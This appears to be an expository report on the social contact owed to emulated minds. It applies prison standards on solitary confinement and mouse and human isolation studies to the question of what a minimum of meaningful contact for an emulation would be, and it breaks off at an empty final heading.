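# What Counts as Meaningful Social Contact for an Emulated Mind

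## What an emulated mind is and who controls its company

An emulated mind is a mind that runs as software copied from a particular brain. The proposed technique is called whole-brain emulation, and no one has yet done it for a human or any other mammal. Neuroscientists want it mainly as a research tool and a way to test treatments, and some people hope it will lead to AI that thinks more like humans. Humans and mice are both social animals, but an emulation of either would have only the company its operators chose to supply, which raises the question of how much company, and what kind, they owe it. No one has measured loneliness in an emulation, so the evidence has to come from others who cannot seek out company, such as prisoners and laboratory animals, and from people who talk to chatbots.

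### Scan, model, run

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), an early paper on how to treat emulated minds, describes three stages: scan one particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware. In practice, scanning starts while the animal is alive. Researchers use electrodes, or fluorescent markers and a microscope, to record its neurons firing. Then they kill the animal, fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which.

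A connectome leaves out a lot, including the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers have to fit these values to recordings, take them from earlier studies or guess.

Whether the finished model counts as an emulation depends on how it produces its behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model whose outputs match the original's, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation produces the same outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report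 that it has none. A companion chatbot is a simulation in this sense, because it can behave like a friend without containing anything that works like a friend's brain.

The model also needs a body and an environment, because a brain with no senses or muscles has nothing to respond to and no way to act. The body can be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated scene. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a working example of the second kind, a virtual fruit fly that the startup showed in March 2026. An event in the simulation, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in a brain model of about 140,000 neurons. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from brain to body, turns it into instructions such as "turn left" or "walk", and moves the body, which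 changes what the fly senses next.

That fly receives only the inputs that somebody has programmed. Its banana is, in effect, a rule for activating sugar-sensing neurons. To give it a companion, the team would have to decide how a second fly looks, smells and feels to the first, and which neurons each of those should activate. Likewise, an emulated person would see a friend's face or hear their voice only if the operator, meaning whoever runs the emulation and controls its surroundings, had arranged to deliver it as input.

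### Where the work stands in late 2026

Emulation is furthest along in the fruit fly. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Eon Systems' simulated fly runs on an earlier map, and the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* replies that ready-made controllers in the virtual body do the walking and grooming, so a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. In its own write-up, Eon is more modest and concedes that learning, hormonal changes and internal state are largely missing. This matters for social contact because a social need is an internal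 state that grows while an animal is alone, feels bad and drives the animal to seek others. Such a need could not build up in a model with hardly any internal state.

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim to map 2 to 3% of the whole brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Cost is one reason the scale is so small. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has since made correction much cheaper.

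Computing power for simulating brains has outpaced the biological data needed to make the simulations realistic. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo. The model could not rewire itself as a living brain does, and it lacked neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that a model can run at this scale and still be incomplete or wrong, and that making it biologically realistic would take far more experimental data. Januszewski and Jain write that modelling the 86 billion neurons of the human brain "remains out of reach".

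The mouse simulation took up to 32 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. An emulation's speed ratio is the number of seconds it experiences for each second that passes outside, so an emulation running at that pace would have a ratio of 1/32. It would experience an hour's visit from a person as less than two minutes. A fast emulation, with a ratio of 100, would spend more than a month alone while a visitor went home and slept for eight hours.

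Operators could also copy an emulation or roll it back, neither of which a jailer can do to a prisoner. A copy is a second running instance that shares the emulation's past up to the moment of copying. A rollback restores the emulation to an earlier saved state and removes its memory of everything since, which might include a month of solitude or a new friendship.

### Whether an emulation would feel anything

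How much this matters depends largely on whether an emulation would be sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad. For animals, Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should treat an emulated animal as they would the original until someone shows that the two differ in a way that matters. If keeping a mouse alone in a bare cage for life is wrong, so is doing the same to an emulated mouse, and an operator who wants to treat it as a mere program has the burden of proof.

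The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that an emulation would contain anyone to protect. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) reports his argument against functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do and how they relate, whatever they are made of. Consciousness might instead depend on the particular hardware of neurons, such as the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. In that case, a model could reproduce all the brain's wiring and firing and feel nothing. Its builders would have to copy the brain below the level of the neuron for the model to have a chance of being conscious.

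An emulation's behaviour cannot settle whether it is conscious, since both sides can expect the same behaviour. The best case for Sandberg's principle rests on the consequences of being wrong. An operator who gives company to an unfeeling program wastes some computing time and some of a visitor's time, but one who withholds it from a conscious emulation may leave a mind alone for as long as the machine runs. The analogy is weaker, though, when the emulation is less faithful. Mineault states that today's virtual fly brains are not conscious, and a model that a short script could replace gives little reason to think otherwise. The rest of this report assumes that a faithful emulation of a social mammal may be conscious.

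Such an emulation would probably get lonely for the same reasons as the original, because it reproduces the causes of the animal's behaviour, including the drive to seek company. Software doesn't need company for warmth or protection from predators, so the drive may no longer serve a purpose. A faithful copy would still have it, just as it would keep a fear of heights that was no longer useful.

An operator might try to delete the emulation's need for social contact, since anyone with access to the system could alter its mental states. But the altered model would no longer emulate the original brain in that respect, which would make it unsuitable for much of the research that people want emulations for. If the emulation is of a human, the operator would also be changing what a person cares about, quite possibly without asking them.

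An emulated mouse needs no calories, and a program that activated its taste and gut neurons at the right times might do for it everything that a meal did for the original mouse. It would be odd to call the emulated mouse starved. Perhaps an operator could supply company in the same way, by sending the signals a companion would produce without there being anyone behind them. The operator could then use the cheapest source of those signals, but would have to find a real companion if the signals alone were not enough.

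### One supplier

Chomanski's paper takes its account of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. On that definition, B is vulnerable to A when B lacks something it needs in order to flourish, B can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Here B is an emulation, A is its operator, and the thing B needs is social contact. The emulation needs contact because it has inherited a social animal's brain. It can get contact only from the operator, even if it has many friends. A sister outside may want to call every evening, but her call passes through the operator's system, and another emulation on the same machine can talk to it only if the operator connects them. Chomanski expects that creators could deny an emulation what it needs with little penalty. They could do so without meaning any harm, like the visitor who went home to sleep.

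One objection is that adults often make themselves vulnerable in love and friendship, and their lives are better for it. Chomanski replies that people rarely need their friends to stay alive, and that they choose the relationship. The second reply matters more when an operator withholds company rather than electricity, because people choose their friends and can look for another if they lose one, but an emulation did not choose its operator. People who arrange their own emulation are a partial exception. If the emulation counts as the same person, they could bargain over its company beforehand, though a mouse could not.

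In Chomanski's version of the definition, vulnerability also comes in degrees. It shrinks when there are more independent suppliers, when what they supply matters less, or when conditions limit their discretion. Chomanski is most hopeful about having more suppliers. Emulations that earn money could hire competing agencies to protect them, or move to whichever jurisdiction treats them best. Chomanski is less hopeful about a central regulator, because its staff would be as self-interested and ill-informed as anyone else, and because there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect current research subjects.

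This remedy will probably fail for animals, as Chomanski admits, because a mouse cannot sign a contract or say which operator it prefers. Existing law may not help much either, since the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, and brain mapping has progressed further in the mouse than in any other mammal. Chomanski's fallback is to let outsiders sue on an animal emulation's behalf and keep part of the damages. They would need a legal standard to sue over, and there is no such standard for company.

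### A floor under the operator's discretion

A social floor would be such a standard. It is the least social contact that an operator must provide, whatever else it uses the emulation for. The emulation would still need company as much as before and could still get it only through the operator, but the operator could no longer withhold it entirely.

The floor is far below a good social life, which includes friends people chose for themselves, who miss them when they are away and sometimes quarrel with them. No operator can supply such friends on demand. The nearest existing model is the United Nations prison rule that defines solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and it doesn't entitle prisoners to friends. An emulation could receive everything the floor requires and still be lonely, as many people in crowded cities are. The operator must offer company,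 but the emulation may decline it.

The floor is low because an operator has to meet it in every case, including a short experiment or a dull commercial job, and somebody outside has to be able to check. Operators may treat the minimum as the target, so a floor that requires the wrong thing could do more damage than one that requires too little. An operator could comply with such a rule by supplying hours of something that does not work as company, and the emulation would still be alone.

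Three kinds of partner might meet the minimum for social contact. Humans could reach the emulation through an interface, such as a voice line, a screen or a virtual body. Other emulations, including copies of the emulation itself, could share its surroundings and run at its speed. Simulated companions, programs that imitate social partners but presumably feel nothing, would be the cheapest and available at any hour, so operators are likely to try them first.

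## How prison reformers defined meaningful human contact

We need a definition of meaningful contact before we can say whether these partners would provide it. Prison reformers needed one too, because a government that isolates a prisoner can nearly always name somebody the prisoner sees. In a recorded interview, Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, says the usual defence is that someone brings the prisoner food, doctors examine them, and guards check on them all the time. If every such encounter were meaningful contact, hardly any prisoner would count as being in solitary confinement.

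### From Istanbul to Rule 44

The phrase goes back to *The Istanbul Statement on the Use and Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2007), which a group of 24 experts, many of them doctors and psychologists, adopted at the International Psychological Trauma Symposium. They described solitary confinement as isolating people in their cells for 22 to 24 hours a day, which typically cuts "meaningful contact with other people" to a minimum. They said the remaining contact was seldom freely chosen, generally monotonous, and often lacking in empathy. They thought the central harm was that many prisoners got too little "meaningful social contact" to stay healthy. They estimated that between a third and 90 per cent of prisoners in solitary confinement suffer ill effects, a range so wide that the underlying studies probably differed a good deal in what they counted.

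Manfred Nowak, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on Torture, was one of the 24, and a 2008 UN report from the Special Rapporteur included the statement as an annex. Méndez, who succeeded Nowak, spoke of "meaningful social contact" in October 2011 when he called for a ban on isolation beyond 15 days, according to Scoop's *UN Special Rapporteur*. In 2013 the committee that monitors the UN treaty against torture recommended that people in solitary confinement should have "meaningful social contact". The recommendation appears in *Observations of the Committee against Torture* (2013), which comments on a planned revision of the UN's 1955 minimum standards for prisoners.

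The General Assembly adopted the revised standards in December 2015 as the Nelson Mandela Rules. Rule 44 defines solitary confinement as holding a prisoner for at least 22 hours a day "without meaningful human contact", and calls it prolonged after 15 days in a row. Rule 43 bans prolonged solitary confinement. None of the rules explains what makes contact meaningful. The rules do not bind governments, but courts and inspectors increasingly rely on them, according to *Monitoring and Evaluating Solitary Confinement* (2019) by Sharon Shalev, a criminologist who inspects isolation units and was another of the 24.

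The earlier documents used "other people" or "social" where Rule 44 uses "human". The difference doesn't matter in a prison, where everyone a prisoner could talk to is human, but it could matter a great deal for an emulation. Another emulation could plainly provide social contact, but an operator might dispute whether that contact is human, and an emulated mouse needs contact with other mice. The drafters were thinking about prisoners, so their choice of word is poor evidence for either side of that dispute.

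### What the Essex experts added

While governments were negotiating the revision, the charity Penal Reform International and the Human Rights Centre at the University of Essex held two meetings of experts and sent the negotiators the experts' recommendations, which became known as the Essex papers. The group met again on 7 and 8 April 2016, after the rules had passed, to work out what the rules required in practice. Penal Reform International's *Essex paper 3* (2017) records what a broad majority of the participants at that meeting agreed on.

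The Essex paper has no legal force, but its definition has become the usual reading of Rule 44, at least in Europe. Harvey Slade and Dirk van Zyl Smit report in *What's new in the 2020 European Prison Rules?* (2020) that the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which inspects prisons across the continent, adopted the definition in its reports on visits to Norway and the United Kingdom.

The definition first describes meaningful contact by its function, as the amount and quality of social interaction and mental stimulation that people need for their mental health. It then lists features that the contact must have. The function explains why those features matter. Without enough contact, prisoners can develop what the paper calls isolation syndrome, whose symptoms include anxiety, depression, distorted perception, paranoia, psychosis and self-harm. The experts also asked prisons to apply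 the definition in good faith and with its purpose in mind, which suggests that the function should decide doubtful cases.

An emulated human would presumably need contact that serves the same function, since it has inherited the same brain. Whether it needs the listed features depends on why each one is listed. The experts seldom gave a separate reason for each feature, and they relied on the purpose of Rule 44 and earlier human rights documents, not on trials comparing different kinds of contact. But most of the reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct from the experts' counter-examples and the complaints from Istanbul.

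### What each criterion guards against

Contact must be **face to face, with no physical barrier**. This rules out prisoners shouting to each other through cell walls or vents. They may be good friends and may talk for hours, but they can't see each other, speak quietly or touch. Méndez calls it ridiculous to treat yelling through a slit in the door as contact, since a prisoner yells because they are isolated. Read literally, the criterion would also exclude a visit through a glass screen.

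**Direct rather than mediated.** Mediated contact passes through a device or program, such as a phone, a screen or a virtual body. The experts gave no example of what is wrong with it, but elsewhere in the paper they quote a warning from the UN's Special Rapporteur that new technology lets prisons keep people "under close surveillance with almost no human interaction". A guard who can check on a prisoner by camera has less reason to visit the cell, so the prisoner may lose a chance to talk. An emulation would be in that position from the start, because its operator could record the activity of every neuron without ever speaking to it.

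The experts said that contact must be more than fleeting or incidental, and they also asked for it to be "sustained" and "continuous rather than abrupt". A guard who brings a food tray, mail or medication to the cell door meets the prisoner in person, but only briefly and only to make the delivery. Without these conditions, a prison could count a day's deliveries as four or five contacts. The paper sets no minimum length for a conversation, so it is unclear whether twelve ten-minute chats would count as two hours of contact.

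**Empathetic.** Under the Essex wording, contact must *enable* empathetic communication, and it implies "an empathetic exchange". A guard could stand in full view in an open doorway for an hour without offering this. WHO's *Solitary confinement as a prison health issue*, a chapter by Shalev, mentions regimes in which a prisoner's only human contact is with silent staff who deliver food and medication. The Essex wording rules out indifference and hostility, but it doesn't specify whether the other person has to feel anything or only respond as an empathetic person would.

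**Genuine dialogue.** In a dialogue, each side answers what the other has just said, which excludes orders, announcements and the radio. The word "genuine" seems to also exclude exchanges in which the prisoner's answers don't affect the next question, as when a guard reads out a list of welfare questions and ticks boxes. "Genuine" might also mean sincere, which would exclude a partner who only pretended to be interested. In prisons, the difference between these two readings rarely matters.

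The Istanbul experts wrote that contact must not be limited to routine, investigation or medical need. They warned that isolation before trial can push people into pleading guilty. If an interrogator is the only person who talks to a prisoner, the interrogator can use the prisoner's need for company as pressure. Méndez mentions US military rules that allow interrogators to separate a detainee for renewable periods of up to 30 days to weaken their resistance. The criterion does not rule out everyone with a job to do, so a nurse who stays to talk after handing over the tablets could well count. For an emulation, the equivalent of the interrogator is probably a researcher who speaks to it only during experiments, or a customer who speaks to it only to assign work.

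The Essex experts asked for empathy but left out two of the Istanbul complaints, that prisoners don't choose their contacts and that the contacts don't vary. Two hours every day with the same talkative chaplain, whom the prisoner can't stand, would meet every Essex criterion. The experts may have left out choice and variety because a prison has few people to offer. Both omissions matter more for an emulation, because its operator selects everyone it will ever meet and could supply the same companion forever.

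The Istanbul experts also warned that isolating prisoners in small groups can sometimes do similar harm to isolating them singly. Three people who see only each other can have sustained, empathetic, face-to-face dialogue. If they suffer anyway, the Essex criteria leave something out, and an operator who assumed that two or three emulations were enough company for each other would be relying on the least secure part of the definition.

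### Whether guards count

In the same interview, Méndez says that contact with prison personnel does not count. He says it has to be with other inmates or with people the prisoner relates to "not in an adversarial way". He attributes this condition to the Nelson Mandela Rules, but Rule 44 does not include it.

The Essex group came to the opposite conclusion. Penal Reform International lists prison staff, outside staff, other prisoners, family and friends as people who could provide meaningful contact, in any combination. Shalev, who was also a member of the group, explains that a guard can qualify by asking prisoners how they are and chatting respectfully about their family, football or the weather, but not by only handing over a tray or escorting them to the exercise yard. She finds that inspectors tend to notice meaningful contact when it is missing, and that talking to the staff helps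 inspectors because it shows how well the staff know each prisoner's needs and triggers.

Most of the other documents agree with Essex that contact with staff can count. The Istanbul Statement lists more contact between staff and prisoners as one way to reduce the harm of isolation, and the UN Committee against Torture wrote that building positive relations with prisoners should be a key part of a prison officer's vocation. Excluding staff would also have a practical drawback. Guards are often the only people within reach of an isolated prisoner, and a prison would have less reason to train them to talk if nothing they said could count.

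Still, Méndez has identified a real problem. A guard can lock the door, write a disciplinary report or pass on what the prisoner says, and a prisoner who knows this may not speak freely, however pleasant the guard is. The Essex rule about purpose addresses part of the problem by stopping prisons from counting interrogations as meaningful contact, but the guard still has this power during a chat about football.

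That power would be much greater over an emulation. The operator's employees could pause it, copy it or delete its memory of the conversation. If all contact with employees counted, the operator could meet the whole requirement with its own staff, and the emulation might never speak to anyone independent. Excluding employees entirely, as Méndez would, seems too strict for the same practical reason as in prisons. A better rule might let employees provide some of the contact and require the rest to come from people who do not answer to the operator.

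### Whether a phone call counts

The Essex experts asked for contact that is "direct rather than mediated". Three pages later, they discussed Rule 38, which obliges prisons to reduce the harm that separation may do to a prisoner. They took this to mean that prisons should try to raise the level of "meaningful social contacts" through compensatory measures, such as more visits, activities with other prisoners, and talks with psychologists, clergy or volunteers. They also called regular contact with family "crucial", and listed letters, phone calls and emails alongside visits as ways to keep it up.

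The passages seem to contradict each other, since a phone call is mediated, but they probably concern separate questions. The definition determines whether someone is in solitary confinement, while compensatory measures make any separation easier to bear. On that reading, a prisoner's nightly call to a daughter does good and the prison ought to allow it, but the call does not count in deciding whether the prisoner is in solitary. Rule 58 of the Mandela Rules fits this reading fairly well. It lists letters and electronic communication separately from visits and gives prisoners both, so a prison cannot offer calls in place of visits.

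There is a good reason for the strict reading, which excludes calls. A phone or tablet costs far less than an hour of somebody's time, so if calls counted, a prison could put a screen in each cell and provide no contact in person. But the strict reading fits badly with the experts' own definition, which is based on what people need for their mental health. If phone calls are crucial to a prisoner, they presumably meet some of that need, yet the strict reading does not count them at all. Whether calls should count has become harder to avoid as a question as more prisons have turned to video calls.

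Everything an emulation perceives, including its own hands, reaches it through a program. If mediated contact never counts, as the strict reading holds, then every emulation is in solitary confinement for as long as it runs, whether its operator gives it a hundred friends or none. Someone could accept that conclusion and argue that nobody should emulate a social animal. Anyone who doesn't accept it has to work out what the requirement of direct contact was meant to protect, and whether some kinds of mediated contact protect it too.

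The idea of compensatory measures may still be worth keeping. It covers contact that an operator has to provide because it helps, but that doesn't count towards the minimum. Letters from a sister outside might be one example. A simulated companion might be another, if it turned out to comfort an emulation without relieving its loneliness.

### Two hours a day

Rule 44 is a definition, so it entitles prisoners to contact only indirectly, by making it unlawful or suspect for a prison to withhold contact for too long. The Council of Europe's *European Prison Rules* (2020) come closest of any prison standards to setting a minimum amount of social contact. Under Rule 53A, prisons must offer "at least two hours of meaningful human contact a day" to people they separate from other prisoners for reasons of safety or security.

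Two hours is roughly the figure one would expect, since it leaves 22 hours of the day without contact. The UN's Rule 44 covers confinement for "22 hours or more" and the European definition covers "more than 22 hours", so a prisoner who gets exactly two hours of contact is in solitary confinement under the UN's wording but not under Europe's.

Like Rule 44, Rule 53A does not define "meaningful human contact". Van Zyl Smit and Slade, who advised on the drafting, call it the hardest term in the revised rules to interpret. The official commentary refers readers to the Essex definition, but Van Zyl Smit and Slade think that definition still needs "further unravelling".

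Some of the surrounding detail would be useful to anyone writing a similar rule for emulations:

- The prison has to *offer* the contact, so a prisoner may turn it down.
- The rule applies even when the prisoner has done nothing wrong. Van Zyl Smit and Slade give the example of someone whom a prison separates because they may have COVID-19, and who should still get the two hours. An operator might likewise have an innocent technical reason for running an emulation on its own.
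- The longer the separation lasts, the more the prison must do to maximise the prisoner's contact with others. The minimum therefore rises with time, which matters for a mind that could run for decades.
- Staff must also visit every separated prisoner daily. The rule lists this visit apart from the two hours, so a quick look round the door presumably does not satisfy both.

One large exception is that prisons may still impose solitary confinement as a punishment, within limits, and prisoners serving it have no right to the two hours. Van Zyl Smit and Slade regard this as a sign of how reluctant prison authorities are to give the practice up. An operator cannot similarly claim to be punishing an emulation, so the exception does not support isolating one.

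The duty is also expensive. Denmark reserved the right not to comply with Rule 53A, citing the safety and welfare of prison staff and a shortage of resources, "especially human resources". Under Rule 4 of the same document, a lack of resources does not justify conditions that infringe prisoners' human rights. If a wealthy state is reluctant to provide two hours of someone's time a day for a fairly small number of prisoners, commercial operators with thousands of emulations will probably look hard for a cheaper kind of partner.

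### Four groups of criteria

The Essex criteria fall into four groups: those about the channel, the timing, the partner and the purpose of the contact. Some groups assume more about the parties than others do.

| Group | Essex criteria | What they probably guard against | What they presuppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Face to face; no physical barrier; direct rather than mediated | Shouting through walls; cameras and screens in place of visits | A human body |
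| Timing | More than fleeting or incidental; sustained; continuous rather than abrupt | Adding up brief encounters at the cell door | Neither a body nor a second mind |
| Partner | Human; empathetic; capable of genuine dialogue | Silent, hostile or scripted company | A second mind |
| Purpose | Not only for routine, investigation or medical need | Using company as a means of pressure; counting chores as company | Neither a body nor a second mind |

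The channel criteria assume two people who have faces and can be in the same room. An emulation has a face only if its operator creates one. The nearest equivalent would be a shared virtual scene in which both parties have expressive bodies. Whether that would have the same effect depends on which signals a brain uses to detect that someone else is present. "Face to face" is probably the wrong description for an emulated mouse, since mice rely heavily on smell and touch.

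The length of contact is easy to measure, but someone has to decide whether to use the emulation's clock or the outside one. The emulation's clock seems right, because its need for company would build up in its own time. If an emulation runs 100 times faster than a human, its full day lasts a little over 14 minutes by the outside clock, and its two hours of company last 72 seconds. No human visitor could provide that company day after day, but another emulation running at the same speed could.

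Whether contact meets the purpose criterion depends on why the operator arranged it, not on what the partner is like. If an emulation had no other contact, an hour of friendly questions from a researcher collecting data would not meet the criterion. An hour with a companion program that the operator runs solely to keep the emulation company would meet it.

That leaves the partner criteria as the main obstacle to using such a program. It could be patient and attentive and answer whatever the emulation said. An observer might well call this an empathetic exchange and a genuine dialogue. The Essex experts never had to decide whether empathy must be felt or only shown, because every partner on their list was a person.

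## How a brain registers that it has company

The Essex experts based their definition on what people need for their mental health, but they didn't say how a brain tracks whether it is getting enough contact. An operator has to know this, because company can help an emulation only if it arrives as input that the emulated brain treats as company. The best evidence comes from mice, whose brains rely heavily on touch to tell whether they are alone.

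### A drive like hunger

When an animal runs short of energy, its brain produces hunger, which gets worse as the shortage grows and drives the animal to look for food until it has eaten enough. In 2019 the neuroscientists Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye proposed that brains regulate social contact in a similar way. In their model, which *Individual differences in social homeostasis* summarises, a detector senses how much contact the animal is getting. A control centre compares this with a set-point, the level that suits the animal, and an effector drives behaviour that makes up the difference.

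Tye and others have since extended the model. In *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (Cressy, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the detector responds to the quality of contact as well as the quantity, and an animal that has had too much company will avoid further contact. The set-point can also move. If an animal goes without company for long enough, its brain may settle on a lower set-point, and the animal may stop looking for company.

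Much of this is still a framework for future experiments, but its central idea can be tested. If social need works like hunger, it should grow with time alone, make the animal more sociable when company returns, and fade once the animal has had enough contact.

### Five days alone

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied social need in adult female mice. They took sisters that lived together, housed one of them alone for up to five days, and reunited her with a cagemate for ten minutes on the first, third and fifth days. During each reunion they timed how long the mice spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under each other. They measured social need by how much this time increased from a session before the isolation, an increase called the social rebound.

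The rebound grew over hours and days of isolation, then levelled off after about five days. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over those five days. Isolated mice took no more interest than usual in a plastic tube or a rubber toy mouse, and they were no more anxious on standard tests, so they seem to have wanted company in particular.

The researchers then used a tiny implanted microscope to watch neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, which also controls hunger, thirst and sleep. One group, the isolation neurons, was active while the mouse was alone, went quiet soon after a cagemate arrived, and became active again when the cagemate left. Another group, the reunion neurons, did the reverse. The more active the isolation neurons were, the larger the rebound. Both groups responded more strongly to a cagemate than to food, a pup or an unfamiliar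 female of another strain.

To find out whether these neurons cause the need for company or only accompany it, the team made them sensitive to light and switched them on or off through an optical fibre. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. When the neurons were switched on before a reunion, the mouse showed a rebound afterwards, as if she had spent the time alone, and longer stimulation produced a larger rebound. Mice also avoided a chamber in which the light switched these neurons on, which suggests that their activity feels bad. Inhibiting the neurons for ten minutes before a reunion made the rebound smaller.

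Activating the reunion neurons also reduced the rebound in isolated mice, and mice preferred the chamber where the neurons were activated. Most of these neurons are inhibitory and connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company probably quiets the isolation neurons partly through them. But inhibiting the reunion neurons during a reunion did not make the rebound larger, which fits this explanation less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have reached too few of the neurons, or that the brain has other ways to register that it has had enough company.

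The bad feeling can also occur without the search for company. When the researchers stimulated only the isolation neurons' connections to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant states, mice avoided the place where they had been stimulated but did not become more sociable. In principle, then, a mouse could suffer from being alone and an operator who watched only her behaviour would miss it.

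### Why touch matters to a mouse

Liu and colleagues next looked for the sense a mouse uses to detect whether she has company. Sight made little difference. The FVB strain, which had the strongest rebound, goes blind from an inherited eye disease, but a sighted version of the strain had a similar rebound.

To test hearing and smell, the team divided a cage with a perforated plastic sheet that let sounds and smells through, with one mouse on one side and two on the other. After three days, the separated mouse showed about as much rebound as one that had lived alone, so by this measure hearing and smelling the other mice did not help her.

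Touch affected how quickly company satisfied the mice. When researchers gave isolated mice a drug that dulls touch-sensing neurons outside the brain and then reunited them with a cagemate, the rebound lasted longer than in untreated mice.

In a further experiment, mice that had lacked certain touch neurons all their lives showed a smaller rebound after isolation. This is surprising if touch is how a mouse knows she has company, because a mouse with a poor sense of touch might then be expected to behave as if she were always lonely. Liu and colleagues think these mice were less sensitive to their social surroundings altogether, so isolation changed less for them. An emulation might likewise seem untroubled by isolation because its sense of touch is badly modelled.

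Fukumitsu, Kaneko and colleagues (2022) had already found something similar with a different measure. In *Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors*, they studied amylin, a signalling molecule that some neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus produce when a female mouse lives with others. The number of neurons making amylin fell by half after two days alone, and by six days the researchers could detect none. The same thing happened when a mouse was kept in a wire-mesh compartment inside a cage of other mice, although she could see, hear and smell them and even touch them a little.

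Mice behind a partition also behaved as if the presence of other mice was not enough. At first they bit at the partition more than mice that were completely alone did. After about an hour and a half, they were more likely than mice in company to sit hunched and still, typically with their eyes closed. Fukumitsu and colleagues conclude that mice need to interact freely.

Touch alone may not be enough either. When the same team put pairs of mice under bright light, which frightens them, the mice huddled together. The huddling did not activate a group of neurons that a friendly reunion activates. But these mice had not been isolated first, which may explain part of the difference.

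### The cloth tunnel

Liu and colleagues also tested touch with no other animal present, an idea they took from Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys and cloth surrogate mothers. They gave mice a choice between a bare plastic tunnel and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, FVB mice preferred the soft one, while mice living in a group had no preference.

The team then measured each isolated mouse's rebound, had her run through a tunnel 30 times over about ten minutes, and measured the rebound again. The rebound fell after the soft tunnel but not after the bare one. Mice that had a soft tunnel in the cage throughout a day of isolation also showed less rebound afterward.

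In mice that had been alone for three days, running through a soft tunnel of fake fur inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons, which track isolation, and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons. These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 isolation neurons and 27 reunion neurons.

The tunnel result may not hold for all mice. C57 mice, a common laboratory strain with a moderate rebound, showed no preference for the soft tunnel even after longer isolation, so touch may matter less to them. It probably still matters somewhat, since the mice that lost their amylin behind wire mesh were also C57s. All six strains tested rebounded after isolation, but BALB/c and DBA did so only weakly.

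Liu and colleagues used only females, because males tend to fight or mate when they meet. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that isolated males also rebound, and that their interest fades during the meeting. But *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* reports that the rebound in males also depends on dopamine neurons in a different part of the brain. The isolation neurons are therefore unlikely to be the only signal of social need.

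Liu's mice were also isolated only briefly. Grammer, Dryer and colleagues (2026), in *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice*, kept adolescent mice alone for four weeks and found roughly the opposite of a rebound. The mice approached others less, froze more when another mouse sniffed them, and hesitated longer before entering a chamber with a mouse in it. These mice were younger than Liu's and alone for longer, so it is unclear which difference mattered. An emulation could be alone for far longer than either group.

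### Ten hours without people

Humans also seem to have a drive of this kind. Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 healthy adults with active social lives spend ten hours alone, without social media, email or fiction. On another day, they went ten hours without food. After each session, the researchers scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers.

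After the day alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than at the start. On a 100-point scale, their craving for company averaged 66, compared with 80 for food after fasting. In a second experiment, reported in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, loneliness and the desire for contact also rose with each hour alone, but going without food had almost twice as large an effect on hunger.

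The scans are harder to interpret. Tomova's team looked at the midbrain, where dopamine neurons respond when people crave food or drugs. In the parts that had responded most to rewards and novelty in a separate task, the response to social pictures was stronger after isolation than after fasting, and the reverse was true for food pictures. But when the researchers defined the region by its anatomy, the difference for social pictures was not significant. The response to social pictures was also not significantly higher after isolation than on an ordinary day. Isolation did clearly lower the response to food.

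Tomova concludes that going without something narrows a person's motivation to the thing they lack. People's reports of what they felt therefore support the comparison with hunger better than their brain activity does.

Participants who had been lonelier in their everyday lives craved company less after the ten hours, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. Their set-points may have dropped, as Cressy and colleagues' model would predict, or people who respond weakly to company may be more likely to become lonely. Either way, an operator should not assume that an emulation that asks for little company needs little.

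Neither experiment varied the kind of contact that ended the isolation. *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), a summary from NCCIH, a US government health centre, reports that Tomova's team thought it vital to find out next how much interaction, and of what kinds, is enough to end the craving. A later experiment began to address this question by letting isolated adolescents use their phones.

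### Inputs an emulation cannot do without

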